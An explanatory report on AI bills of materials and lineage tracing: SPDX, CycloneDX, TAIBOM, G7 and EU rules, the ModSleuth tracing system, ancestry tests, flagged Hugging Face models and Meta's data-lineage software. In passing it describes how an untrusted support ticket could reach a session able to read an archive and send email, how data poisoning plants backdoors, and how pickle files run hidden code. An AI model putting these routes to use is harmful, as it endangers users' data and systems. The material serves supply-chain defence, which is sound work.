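The relationship type has to come from a fixed list, so a program can find every "trained on" link no matter who wrote the file. The last line means that the model had other training data that the entry doesn't name. An entry can also have start and end times, and another entry of the type "has evidence" can point to the log or configuration file that supports the first.

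A program that searches the file must account for the direction of each link. "Trained on" points from the model to the dataset, opposite to the way the data moved. To find what a poisoned archive affects, the program must follow "trained on" links backward and links such as "generates" forward.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers extended SPDX to cover AI. In 2021, a working group began holding weekly calls that anyone could join. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part, though only 20 had attended more than six meetings. The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. Each field had to be relevant and possible to represent, and the group had to agree that it was necessary. The members wanted a list short enough that people would fill it in.

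SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added an AI profile and a Dataset profile, each a set of fields for one kind of asset. The AI profile requires only five fields: a model's supplier, release time, download location, version and main purpose. A model's entry can therefore be valid without a link to any training data. The Dataset profile requires six fields.

SPDX 3.0 has 59 types of relationship. In January 2026, SPDX (2026) published a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing and warned that some features might change or disappear. According to *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026), the candidate has 76 types of relationship and new profiles, including ones for services and operations. The 2021 edition of the formal international standard predates the AI fields, but ISO/IEC has included both profiles in a draft of the next edition.

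### The support assistant as an SPDX file

The table shows how the company could record the main connections of wiring A, after the fine-tuning, in SPDX 3.0. It assumes that the company fine-tuned a downloaded model and tested the result on a set of old tickets.

| Connection | Closest SPDX 3.0 entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded model → company's model | Model "descendant of" downloaded model | Good |
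| Archive → weights | Model "trained on" archive | Good |
| Test tickets → test of the model | Model "tested on" test tickets | Good |
| Template → sessions | Template "configures" model | Loose: doesn't show that the template wraps a stranger's text |
| Session 1 → email tool | Model "uses tool" email tool, at run time | Loose: doesn't show whom the tool can write to, or whether staff approve each email |
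| Ticket form → session 1 | None | There is no entry for a session, and "has input" applies to software builds |
| Session 2 → staff screen | None | As above, with "has output" |

The file records the build-time connections well and the run-time connections badly. The most serious gap is that it has no entry for a session. If it has one entry for the model and attaches everything to that entry, wiring A and wiring B produce almost the same file, although only one of them lets a stranger's ticket into a session that can open the archive.

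An engineer could invent a software component for each session and join it to the form with the catch-all relationship type "other". But SPDX doesn't define a direction for "other", and another company's program couldn't interpret the invented component.

The fields for software builds do help with recording training. The company could describe each training run as a build, with the datasets as inputs and the weights as output. The map would then have a node for each run, which is needed because of Clarke and colleagues' backdoor results. The number of examples from each dataset would have to go in a comment.

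### CycloneDX

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Its machine-learning bill of materials lists models and datasets as components and attaches a model card to each model. The card can name the training data, architecture type, inputs and outputs, and known limitations. A separate field lists the older models that a model descends from. All other connections use a general "depends on" link, which shows that one component needs another but not why.

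CycloneDX handles run-time connections better than SPDX 3.0 does. Its service entries can list the data that flows in and out, along with its classification, source and destination. The company could describe each session as a service. Session 1 would have the ticket form as a source and outgoing email as a destination, while session 2 would have the archive and the staff screen, so the record would show how their connections differ. The company could include the prompt template as configuration data. There is still no standard field for the rule that staff must approve each email, so the company would have to define its own.

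The current standard is the second edition of Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), which corresponds to version 1.7. Its maintainers scheduled version 2.0 for autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December. They say it covers threats to a system and what the system does with data, which could fill some of these gaps.

### TAIBOM and doubts that travel downstream

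An SPDX or CycloneDX file can state that a model was trained on a certain dataset, but the reader has to trust whoever wrote the file. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter record. Every dataset, piece of code, set of weights and configuration gets a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The person responsible signs the hash, and each signed record refers to the records of the things it came from.

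These references follow the order in which people make models. Individual datasets form a data pack. The data pack and the training code go into a trained system, which produces weights. A configuration refers to the weights, and the configuration and the code that runs the model make up the system that people use. A statement about the integrity of one component can pass along this chain, even when a different organisation is responsible for each stage.

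Suppose the company fine-tunes the support assistant on its own old tickets and on a set of sample replies that it bought. The seller later admits that an intruder may have edited the replies. The company could rate each component 2 if it has verified it, 1 if it is doubtful and 0 if it is known to be bad, and then apply a simple rule:

standing of a component = the lowest of its own rating and the standings of everything it was made from

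The tickets stay at 2 and the bought replies drop to 1. The data pack that contains the replies also drops to 1, followed by the weights and then both sessions of wiring A, although nobody has touched those files. The training code stays at 2 because it wasn't made from the replies. If the company retrains the model without the replies, the new weights and the sessions that use them go back to 2.

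This rule is deliberately blunt, and applying it to every doubt would make it useless. Most language models were trained partly on web pages that nobody can vouch for, so nearly every system would score 1. A company would need to track specific doubts, such as "the seller's replies after 3 March", and see which systems each one affects.

The rule also misses risks that arise only when datasets are combined. The poisoned lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment produced a backdoor only when mixed with clean ones. An auditor who had tested each dataset in its own training run could have rated both 2, and the rule takes the lowest rating, so the result would also have been 2.

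A more basic limit is that signatures can't show that a dataset was clean when it was signed. They can prove that it is the same file somebody signed, which would expose later tampering by an intruder. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" in their sense doesn't mean secure, but their comparison with other formats lists data poisoning as something TAIBOM detects.

The comparison is also unfair to SPDX. SPDX 3.0 had already added a Dataset profile with fields for origin, collection and intended use, and its "trained on" and "tested on" links record a dataset's role. Safronov and colleagues nonetheless write that SPDX treats datasets as generic files, with no fields for their role or origin. TAIBOM's real addition is the requirement to sign each record and each link to the record before it.

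### What official texts require

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, agreed by the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies and the European Commission. They supplement the general minimum elements for software, whose latest version is the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners abroad.

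ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency's notice about the elements, describes the result as a mapping of components and their dependencies. That is generous. Of the 50 elements, most are properties of a single asset, such as a name, licence or hash. Four ask for relations:

- which software component includes another, or largely derives from it
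- how data flows between the system's components, for instance from source to destination
- which earlier model this one came from, as part of the model's description
- which software produced a dataset, and which other dataset it derives from

The second could cover nearly everything that SPDX 3.0 leaves out. Its examples include outside services that the system calls, as well as messages between agents. But a supplier can meet it with a "link, reference, or description", so a diagram in a PDF would be enough, even though no program could search it reliably.

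No element links a dataset to a particular model. If the company added a second model to sort the tickets by topic, its bill of materials would list two models and several datasets marked as used for fine-tuning or testing, and a reader might have to guess which dataset went into which model. The working group also considered an element for how much a system can decide on its own, but left it out, partly because countries may treat autonomy differently.

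Annex IV of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for makers of high-risk AI systems, which would not normally include an ordinary customer-support assistant. It lists the technical documentation these makers must prepare. They have to explain how the software components build on or feed into each other, how the system interacts with outside hardware and software, and how they used or modified any third-party models. They also have to describe the training data and its sources. They can do all of this in prose, and they keep the documents for the authorities, so customers may never see them. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out in *Driving AI Transparency* that the Act doesn't require an AIBOM.

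The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Readers who depend on the date can check the amended Act.

### What 97,940 generated records contain

A format helps only if the people who have the information fill it in. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much information an automatic tool could gather about open models. They selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from the 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, and ran OWASP's AIBOM generator on each. The generator reads a model's page and files and writes a CycloneDX record.

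The generator also scores each record out of 100. It works out the share of fields present in each of five categories and multiplies it by the category's weight. The averages were as follows:

| Category | Fields present, on average | Weight | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% | 20 | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 40.0% | 20 | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 81.8% | 20 | 16.4 |
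| Model card | 19.5% | 30 | 5.9 |
| Links to outside material | 68.0% | 10 | 6.8 |

That adds up to about 57. The generator then deducts a percentage if important fields are missing, which brought the average down to 54.3. The highest score was 68.7, shared by 269 models, and the lowest was 46.6.

The score makes the records look more complete than they are. The required fields are the name and version of the format, the record's serial number and its own version number, and the generator can fill in all of them without any information about the model. Every record therefore starts with 20 points. Nearly every record also had a description, but it was just a placeholder in all except 211 of the 97,940.

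The individual fields are more useful for judging whether anyone could draw a map from these records.

| Field | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Download location | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Intended use | 0% |

A search forward from a poisoned dataset would miss at least three in five models, because their records list no datasets. About 84% of records for image classifiers listed datasets, compared with only 38% of those for text generators, the kind of model a support assistant needs. Records were also more likely to list datasets when the publisher had linked a research paper (65%) than when it hadn't (35%).

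Even 39% probably overstates how many records have a full list, since the field counts as present if it lists only one dataset out of twenty. But some publishers may describe their data in ordinary sentences that the generator doesn't pick up. The zero for intended use almost certainly comes from the generator, because many model pages on Hugging Face have a section on it. Eleven fields, seven of them from the model card, were empty in every record, and Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's extraction rules may have influenced the results. The results therefore don't separate information that publishers left out from information that the tool missed.

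The researchers collected information from Hugging Face about which model each model came from, where publishers had given it, but they don't include this field in their reported measurements. The omission matters because many of the dangers shown in the laboratory, such as altered templates and tampered base models, pass from one model to another through this link. When a publisher leaves the link out, an outsider can sometimes infer it from other evidence, as a system called ModSleuth is designed to do.

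### Why suppliers don't publish and buyers don't ask

In a June 2026 memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Friedman and Leiserson describe a deadlock. Because nobody has agreed on a minimum set of facts, suppliers don't know what to publish and buyers don't know what to ask for, so suppliers see little demand. Toolmakers can't tell which features to build. Friedman and Leiserson think the G7's elements haven't settled the matter, because a list that nobody has to follow can't serve as a minimum and because entries such as "security controls" are too open-ended for two companies to fill in the same way.

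The strongest commercial reason for leaving fields blank is that many of the largest model makers treat their training data and the ancestry of their models as trade secrets. The gaps are therefore likely to be worst for the models that most companies use, and a study of open models on Hugging Face can't cover any of those. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark them as "known unknowns". That has some value even if no supplier ever discloses more, since a buyer who sees "origin withheld" knows where the record is incomplete.

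The other objection, which the memo treats as serious, is the amount of work involved. Datasets change, go by several names and can be so large that even computing a hash is difficult. If each customer demands a different set of facts, the supplier has to repeat the work for each one, and some of those facts won't help reduce risk. Within a single company, software can collect lineage automatically, as it does at Meta, which may remove much of this work. But automatic collection covers only the company's own systems, so a company that downloads a model still depends on what the publisher chose to record.

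Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with an easier demand, a contract that requires the supplier to keep an inventory of its software, models, datasets, tools and services and to answer questions about it when a new threat appears. The supplier would not have to hand over the inventory. Meanwhile, a group from industry, government and research would agree on the minimum, which governments would then require. The payment card industry's security standard already requires an inventory of software components.

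This approach protects trade secrets, but the buyer has to take the supplier's word for it, as the memo concedes. An inventory of this kind could also be just a list. A supplier could report truthfully that it uses a certain dataset and a certain email tool and never mention that a path runs from one to the other. (Friedman led the US government's work on software bills of materials for years, so he is hardly a neutral judge of whether to extend them to AI.)

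A detailed map would also help an attacker. The support assistant's map would show that strangers' tickets reach a session that can send email, and that the weights in that session may contain customer records. It would also name the company that sold the sample replies, and that company might be easier to break into. Secrecy is only a partial defence, since researchers found the paths through GitHub's server, Copilot and Cline without a map from the makers. But they were experts with time to search, and a published map would spare less skilled attackers most of that work.

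There is a good case for suppliers telling customers about build-time connections, because customers can't discover these alone and need to know about them to respond when a dataset or base model turns out to be bad. Run-time connections mostly concern whoever operates the system and can cut them, and the operator gets nearly all the benefit of mapping them without sharing the map.

The hard cases are run-time connections inside a product that someone else operates. Copilot's customers could not have known that an approved Teams service would fetch outside addresses on request. Some might have restricted Copilot if they had known. Microsoft could have told them in confidence, but information shared with every company that uses Microsoft 365 would soon have leaked.

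## Reconstructing undocumented connections between models and datasets

When a supplier doesn't disclose where a model came from, an outsider can sometimes work it out. A research paper may mention a dataset that the model's web page leaves out, a training script may load another, and the model's own files contain further clues. But in a survey of 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them, only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*).

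More distant ancestors also matter, because a licence condition or a flaw can originate several steps back. In the subliminal learning experiments, a model's preferences even passed to another model through lists of numbers.

### How ModSleuth traces a model

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that automates the search. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which already handles long technical documents well. The researchers had more trouble deciding what counts as a connection and working out which model a vague name refers to.

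ModSleuth distinguishes two kinds of dependency. A direct dependency affects the model's weights, as do a training dataset, a model that generated part of that dataset, software that turned scanned pages into text, and a classifier that selected which pages to keep. Anything used to make one of these also counts, such as the classifier's training data. An indirect dependency, such as a recipe borrowed from another team, influences the developers' decisions without entering training. ModSleuth ignores ordinary citations and models that appear only for comparison.

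The same model can be a direct or an indirect dependency, depending on how it is used. It is direct if it grades answers during training, because its grades change the weights of the model being trained, and indirect if it only grades the finished model's test answers.

ModSleuth groups edges into operations, each of which describes one event in a model's development. Suppose a team has one model rewrite maths problems, a second solve them and a third throw out wrong solutions. The operation groups the three edges and describes in a sentence what each model did, with a general label and excerpts from the source. Separate edges would show only that the three models were involved with the dataset. ModSleuth can sometimes recover quantities too. By combining a configuration file with a script, it found that one maths dataset made up 1.36% of a training mixture for Nvidia's Nemotron models.

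Vague names are a problem because a paper might mention "Olmo 3 32B" when several models fit that description. ModSleuth arranges the possibilities in an identity lattice, which runs from general to specific:

- Olmo 3
- Olmo 3, 32B
- Olmo 3, 32B, Think (linked to an exact download page)

It attaches each edge at the most specific level the evidence supports. If the paper gives only the name "Olmo 3 32B", the edge stays at the middle level until another source, such as a training script, identifies the exact model. Someone tracing a flaw in the Think version should therefore treat middle-level edges as possible matches and check them by hand.

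The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the official papers, web pages, code and announcements for a release.
2. List every model and dataset they mention, and place each name in the lattice.
3. Read the sources again and draw the edges, with evidence for each. Merge duplicates and flag contradictions for review.
4. Do the same for the upstream models and datasets, then for whatever lies upstream of those.

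### From Llama's ratings to SmolLM3

One chain that ModSleuth found leads to SmolLM3, a small open language model from Hugging Face. It begins with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from Meta, which rated web pages for their educational value. Developers trained a classifier on these ratings and used it to select mathematical web pages for a dataset called FineMath. Hugging Face then trained SmolLM3 on FineMath.

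- Llama-3-70B-Instruct → ratings → classifier → FineMath → SmolLM3

SmolLM3's page lists FineMath but doesn't mention Llama. FineMath's page describes the filtering, and the classifier's page gives the link to Llama. A reader has to open all three to see the whole chain.

The pages in FineMath come from the web, but Llama's ratings helped determine which of them SmolLM3 learned from. A flaw in those ratings could have kept bad pages in or good ones out. The ratings also raise a legal question, because Llama 3's licence forbids using its output to improve most other language models. Adhikesaven and colleagues say it is unclear whether this covers ratings used to train a filter.

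Some of ModSleuth's other chains rest on weaker evidence. The main paper on DR Tulu, a model for research tasks, says that OpenAI models generated its training data. Its appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, a tool whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. This default is a good reason to ask the developers about Claude, but it doesn't prove which model they used.

### What ModSleuth found in four releases

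The researchers chose four releases with unusually good public documentation: SmolLM3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI, where two of the researchers work. The resulting map has 2,526 nodes (1,443 datasets and 1,083 models) and 9,112 edges. The longest chains, which lead to two versions of Olmo 3, are eight hops long.

ModSleuth also found many related models, such as earlier members of the same families, so 7,458 of the edges are in parts of the map that aren't upstream of any of the four releases. The remaining 1,654 edges are upstream of at least one.

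To compare ModSleuth with other systems, the researchers used a narrower count that includes only edges found while investigating the release in question. They gave the other systems the whole task in a single prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each claimed edge against its sources, and the researchers counted only the edges it confirmed.

| System | Olmo 3 | Nemotron 3 Super | DR Tulu | SmolLM3 | Total |
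|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 59 | 156 | 46 | 53 | 314 |
| Claude Code, single prompt | 91 | 78 | 37 | 69 | 275 |
| ModSleuth | 305 | 613 | 44 | 98 | 1,060 |

ModSleuth itself uses Claude Code, so the gap between 275 and 1,060 comes from how it organises the work. Part of the gain may reflect more searching, since ModSleuth starts a new investigation for each upstream asset. It had no advantage on DR Tulu, whose map contains only 17 ancestors.

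The 1,654 edges upstream of the four releases break down as follows:

| What the edge records | Edges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset used for training | 813 | 49.2% |
| An operation on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it | 350 | 21.2% |
| Inherited weights | 28 | 1.7% |
| Evaluation, or trial versions that informed decisions | 360 | 21.8% |
| Borrowed methods | 103 | 6.2% |

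The upstream asset is a model in at least nine-tenths of the 350 operations, so other models shaped these releases far more often by working on their data than by passing on weights. The proportions would be different for a typical model on Hugging Face, which is fine-tuned from an existing one. But much of the base model's own history could look like this table.

Across the whole map, 23.5% of the edges appeared only in training code and 30.5% only in papers and technical reports. Hugging Face pages could have supported at most 40% of them, so a tool that reads only those pages, as the AIBOM generator mostly does, would miss the rest even with perfect extraction.

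The map also shows where a flaw would spread furthest. Models from Alibaba's Qwen family directly shaped the training of 167 other assets, and Meta's Llama models shaped 157.

The map could also help buyers who rely on published scores. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on data derived from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, and then reported the model's score on that test. For Nemotron-Cascade, another Nvidia team removed training examples from any software project that appears in the test.

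### How far to trust the reconstructed map

ModSleuth can find only connections that developers have disclosed somewhere in public. A company that publishes less will have a smaller map, so a short list of ancestors doesn't mean a model is safe. The gaps are probably largest for closed models.

The share of declared connections that ModSleuth found is also unknown, because there is no complete map to compare its results with. The researchers spent many hours trying to map a single model's connections by hand and still couldn't produce a reasonably exhaustive graph.

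The checking is also not fully independent, because one Claude model extracted the edges and another Claude model verified them, so both could misread a source in the same way. The researchers don't report how many claims the checker rejected. All 1,654 edges upstream of the four releases count as verified, so either none failed or the failures had already been removed.

Long chains deserve the most suspicion when there is no error rate. If each edge had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of eight edges would be entirely right only 66% of the time. ModSleuth stores the supporting excerpts, so before a company replaces a model because of a distant ancestor, someone can read the evidence for each step.

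### Family trees and the software built on them

Other maps cover far more models but record fewer kinds of connection. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers all 1.86 million models public on Hugging Face at the time. Its family trees are based on tags in which uploaders name the original model and how they changed it. The tags cover fine-tuning, add-on adapters, merging several models into one, and quantization, which stores weights less precisely to make a model smaller.

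IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 models derived directly from it, five were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized. Only two of the fine-tuned models had descendants. The count is complete only if every uploader filled in the tag that names the parent model.

Descriptions in the trees also change quickly from parent to child. Fine-tuned models with the same parent had more similar metadata than a parent and its child did, apparently because developers tend to make the same kinds of change. Descendants' documentation gets shorter and relies more on templates, and their licences tend to become more permissive, sometimes contrary to the original terms. A company therefore can't assume that a model's page includes the information on its parent's page. Laufer and colleagues compared only descriptions, so their results don't show whether models with the same parent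 also share flaws.

A family tree of models doesn't show which software uses them, which a security team also needs to know. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the links from applications to models and datasets. They searched GitHub for projects using 23 Python libraries that load models from Hugging Face. A program then found the commands in each project's code that load a model and extracted the model's name. From each model, the researchers followed Hugging Face's metadata back to its base models and training datasets until they found nothing new.

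The finished map connects 708 datasets and 3,988 models to 12,180 code repositories. It leaves out projects where the program couldn't determine the model's name from the code, for instance because a user chooses the model while the software runs. The search also covered only repositories with at least five stars, GitHub's version of a "like", so it missed many small projects.

The researchers built the map to look for licence conflicts and found at least one in 52% of the chains. That figure depends on a strict definition of conflict, which can include a missing licence or differences between two permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2.0. They reported 60 conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 by the time of publication. The same map could show which applications depend on a poisoned dataset, but only where a model's publisher had listed the dataset.

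### Guessing missing details from a model's files

When a model's documentation is missing, its files may help. Most language models on Hugging Face come with a configuration file, which software needs to load them. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) used the names of the settings in this file and the model's tags to predict missing facts about the model.

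A child model keeps 98.2% of its parent's settings on average, so the few it adds or drops are clues to how it was made. For instance, a new setting for the number of bits per weight suggests that someone quantized the model. The researchers combined the setting names and tags into a "semantic fingerprint" and trained a classifier on models for which they already had the answer.

The method takes a model's parent from the uploader's declaration rather than inferring it, then predicts how the child was made from that parent, along with the child's licence, task and two technical details. The declarations are often useless, since some give only a temporary folder on the uploader's computer. About 93% of the 317,133 models in the study had an entry for the parent, but these entries yielded only 150,951 usable pairs of parent and child.

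These are the classifier's error rates in cross-validation, in which the researchers repeatedly held back part of the data for testing:

| Predicted fact | Errors across all models | Average error rate per category |
|---|---|---|
| How the child was made | 8.6% | 33.3% |
| Licence | 21.4% | 42.7% |
| Task | 6.6% | 22.1% |

The last column gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. Results there are much worse because the classifier does well on ordinary fine-tuned models and badly on unusual ones. Emphasizing rare categories in training cut the average error across categories for how the child model was made to 17.7%, but raised the error across all models to 22.7%.

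The true error rates could be higher for the models that most need the method. Ajibode and colleagues had no independent record of how each child model was made, so they labeled each one by searching its configuration file, tags and name for words such as "merged" or "4bit". They trained the classifier on the same configuration files and tags. They removed words that exactly matched a label, but related clues remained, and a model without any words like "merged" or "4bit" may be harder to classify.

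Licence predictions that are wrong in one case out of five are too unreliable for legal decisions. They might still be good enough for deciding which models a person should look at first, if the map marks them as predictions.

### Testing for shared ancestry

Researchers have also developed tests that compare two models' weights to detect whether one descends from the other. One approach uses the order of the units inside a layer of a neural network. This order is arbitrary, since swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's behavior, and it depends on the random numbers that training started from. Fine-tuning adjusts the connections but keeps the order, so the twelfth unit in a fine-tuned model still resembles the twelfth unit in its parent.

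A tester can therefore compare two models unit by unit and score how well they match, then shuffle one model's units 999 times and score each shuffle. If the models started from independent random weights, the original order is as likely to score highest as any of the shuffles, which gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance. For a parent and child, the original order should score well above every shuffle.

That fixes the false alarm rate at 0.1%, but not the miss rate. The test could miss a child model if its developers trained it for a very long time or merged it with other models. A dishonest publisher could also defeat this simple version of the test by shuffling the model's units before release.

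Even a low rate of false alarms produces many false matches in a large search. Comparing one model with 1.86 million candidates at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,860 of them. A million shuffles per comparison would reduce that to about two, but would require much more computation. The test only works on models with layers of the same size, which shortens the list of candidates. It is better suited to checking a single claim, such as whether the model a company has downloaded descends from the one its publisher names.

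When the weights are secret, a tester can send the same prompts to two models and compare their answers or their next-word probabilities. Closely related models should respond similarly, but so might unrelated models trained on the same web pages or on the same teacher model's answers, and the tester can't easily tell which connection caused the resemblance.

Neither kind of test would reveal the chain from Llama to SmolLM3. SmolLM3's developers trained it from scratch, so the order of its units is unrelated to Llama's, and a weight test would correctly show that it isn't a descendant. Testing its behaviour wouldn't help much either, because Llama's ratings only affected which pages stayed in the dataset, and another sensible filter would probably have kept many of the same ones. To isolate Llama's influence, a tester would need a second SmolLM3 trained on pages chosen by a different filter,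 and nobody is likely to pay to train one.

A model that judges answers during training leaves a similarly faint trace. It affects which answers are rewarded, but competent judges often agree, so the trained model may look much the same whichever judge the developers used. A model that writes training text leaves more evidence, since a model trained on that text may pick up phrases that the first model uses often. Those phrases are still weak evidence, because so many models have been trained on one another's output.

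Adhikesaven and colleagues conclude that undocumented connections are difficult, if not impossible, to recover unless someone discloses them. For their four releases, a test of model weights could have confirmed at most the 28 edges that represent inherited weights.

### When an ancestor has a security flaw

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied how far models with known security problems spread. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Its scanner looks for code that runs when someone opens the model's file, backdoors built into the model's structure, and unsafe operations that run while the model is in use.

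The first kind is the most common among the models examined closely. Many older model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code as it loads. A newer format, safetensors, avoids this by storing only the numbers.

To find out who used the flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the models' exact names and followed the "base model" tags on Hugging Face.

| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
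|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 children |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Apps hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 apps |

These figures measure exposure and don't show that anyone was attacked. A model's name in a repository doesn't prove that the software ever loads the model. The flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. The flags come from an automated scanner, which can be wrong.

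A closer analysis of 1,156 non-test Python files gives better evidence of risk. The researchers found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched the model's reported flaw. In 272 of them, the loading function had no safeguard against hidden code, and in another 261 the developer had switched the safeguard off or left it unspecified. The danger of leaving it unspecified depends on the default in the installed version of the library. None of the recurring code patterns included a check of the model's origin or fingerprint.

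Descent from a flagged model is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the child has the same flaw. Of the 419 children, 43 (about 10%) had flags of their own. The overall share of flagged models would be roughly 1%, based on the 1.4 million repositories Protect AI had scanned by April 2025, so children of flagged models seem to be flagged far more often than average.

Some of those nine in ten may never have been scanned. One popular flagged model, a sentiment classifier, has 24 fine-tuned children, most of which had no scan results. Only four had moved from the older format to safetensors.

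A clean parent isn't much reassurance either. Among the flagged models, 3,765 name a parent, and according to Nguyen and colleagues only 57 of them have a parent that is flagged as well. (This number ought to equal the 43 flagged children, since both count flagged models with a flagged parent, so at least one of the searches probably missed some links.)

Whether a child model inherits a flaw from its parent depends largely on where the flaw is. Code hidden in the parent's pickle file runs when a developer opens the file to fine-tune the model. The developer then saves the trained weights to a new file, which normally won't contain the hidden code, though anyone who reposts the original file passes the code on. If the parent's weights contain a backdoor, the child starts out with it, and fine-tuning may or may not remove it.

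A search forward from a flagged model therefore gives a list of descendants to scan, but the search should also identify the computers that opened the original file. Suppose Protect AI flagged the model that the company downloaded for its support assistant. The fine-tuned version might pass every scan, but the computer that did the fine-tuning would have had access to the customer archive when it opened the suspect file.

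## How Meta maps data flows into and out of its models

A company that maps its own systems has evidence that outsiders lack, including source code, query logs and training configurations, but the job is still hard. In March 2022, a court-appointed expert asked two Facebook engineers what personal data was stored in some 55 of the company's subsystems. The Intercept (2022) reported that engineering director Eugene Zarashaw said no single person could answer, and that even a team would need significant effort to do so. When the expert said that someone must have a diagram, Zarashaw replied that the engineers rarely made them and that "the code is its own design document often". A spokesperson for Meta, Facebook's owner, said it was no surprise that one engineer didn't know where all the user data was.

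Meta has since published an unusually detailed description of software that draws the map automatically. The company built it for privacy, mainly to enforce purpose limitation. Under this principle, a company may use data only for the purposes it has stated. For example, people on Facebook Dating can enter their religion to help find matches, and Meta says it won't use this to personalise other Facebook products. To keep that promise, Meta has to know which tables and models the information reaches.

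### What had to exist first

Software can't record a connection between two assets until it can identify both of them. In its main account of the lineage system, from January 2025, Meta lists three preparatory steps, which took several years across millions of assets:

- making an inventory of the assets, such as data tables and AI models
- writing a schema for each asset, which lists its fields
- labeling the fields to show what they contain

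According to an April 2025 post, Meta had over 100 million schemas from more than 100 data systems, and thousands of engineers had contributed. The labels come from one shared vocabulary, so a Dating user's religion should have the label "faith and spirituality" in every system that stores it.

Labeling is difficult because the same field name can mean different things. In Meta's (2026) example, a field called "age" holds a person's age, which needs protection, in one table and the number of seconds a temporary file may be kept in another. When a language model mislabeled the second kind, rewriting its instructions didn't reliably help, but it did help to show the model how the code used the field and where the data came from.

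Engineers use the labels to read the map, and the map helps to assign the labels, so a mistake in one could reinforce a mistake in the other. Meta reduces this risk by hiding any existing privacy label from the language model, so that its output depends on other evidence. In the system Meta described in 2026, fixed rules handle about 85% of cases. The language model handles the rest, using roughly 400 times as much computation per case as the rules. People review uncertain cases and any new rule that could weaken protection.

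Meta warns that errors in the labels carry over to everything built on them. It also explains that a high accuracy score can hide errors in rare categories. If 10 fields out of 1,000 contain religious data, a program that labels none of them as religious is still right 99% of the time. Meta found one classifier that scored well overall but missed many examples of a rare sensitive category.

### Following religion from a form to a model

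Once the assets have identifiers and labels, the software can look for connections between them. For religion in Facebook Dating, the main path looks like this:

- profile form → web server → log → warehouse tables → training table → ranking model

Meta stores data in the warehouse and processes it there in bulk, and the ranking model suggests matches. No single method covers the whole path because each part leaves different evidence.

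On the web servers, Meta starts with static code analysis, which works through a program without running it and finds the routes that data could take. This can produce false alarms, since some of those routes go through code that never runs. Meta therefore also uses Privacy Probes, which watch real requests. A probe takes a sample of requests, copies the values at the source and at each sink, and compares them. It also keeps the time and the sequence of function calls as evidence. Meta gives three examples:

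| Value at the source | Value at the sink | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheist | Atheist | Exact match | High |
| Buddhist | A longer record containing "religion: Buddhist" | Source value contained in the sink | High |
| Catholic, Christian | Count: 2 | No match | Low |

How soon a probe finds a rare route depends on the share of requests Meta samples, which Meta doesn't publish. If Meta sampled one request in 1,000, a route used 100 times a day would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a given day's sample and about a 95% chance of appearing over a month.

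In the warehouse, most processing uses SQL, a language for querying tables. Meta logs the queries and analyses their text to find the tables and columns each one reads and writes. This works even when the values change, because the query contains the calculation. Some jobs use other programming languages and leave separate records of what they read and what they wrote. The software joins these records using details they share, such as a job number.

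Meta finds the last link, from table to model, in the training configuration, the file that specifies what the training software uses. For the Dating model, this file lists a training table and a feature called a "religion score", apparently a number calculated from users' religious views. Meta also records links during training, for instance when the software loads the data. It can link the data to the model without finding anyone's religion in the model's weights, which would be far harder.

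The walk-through is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a record of a real data path. The warehouse query in its example fills a table for safety work, but the ranking model trains on a different table, and Meta doesn't describe the query that fills it.

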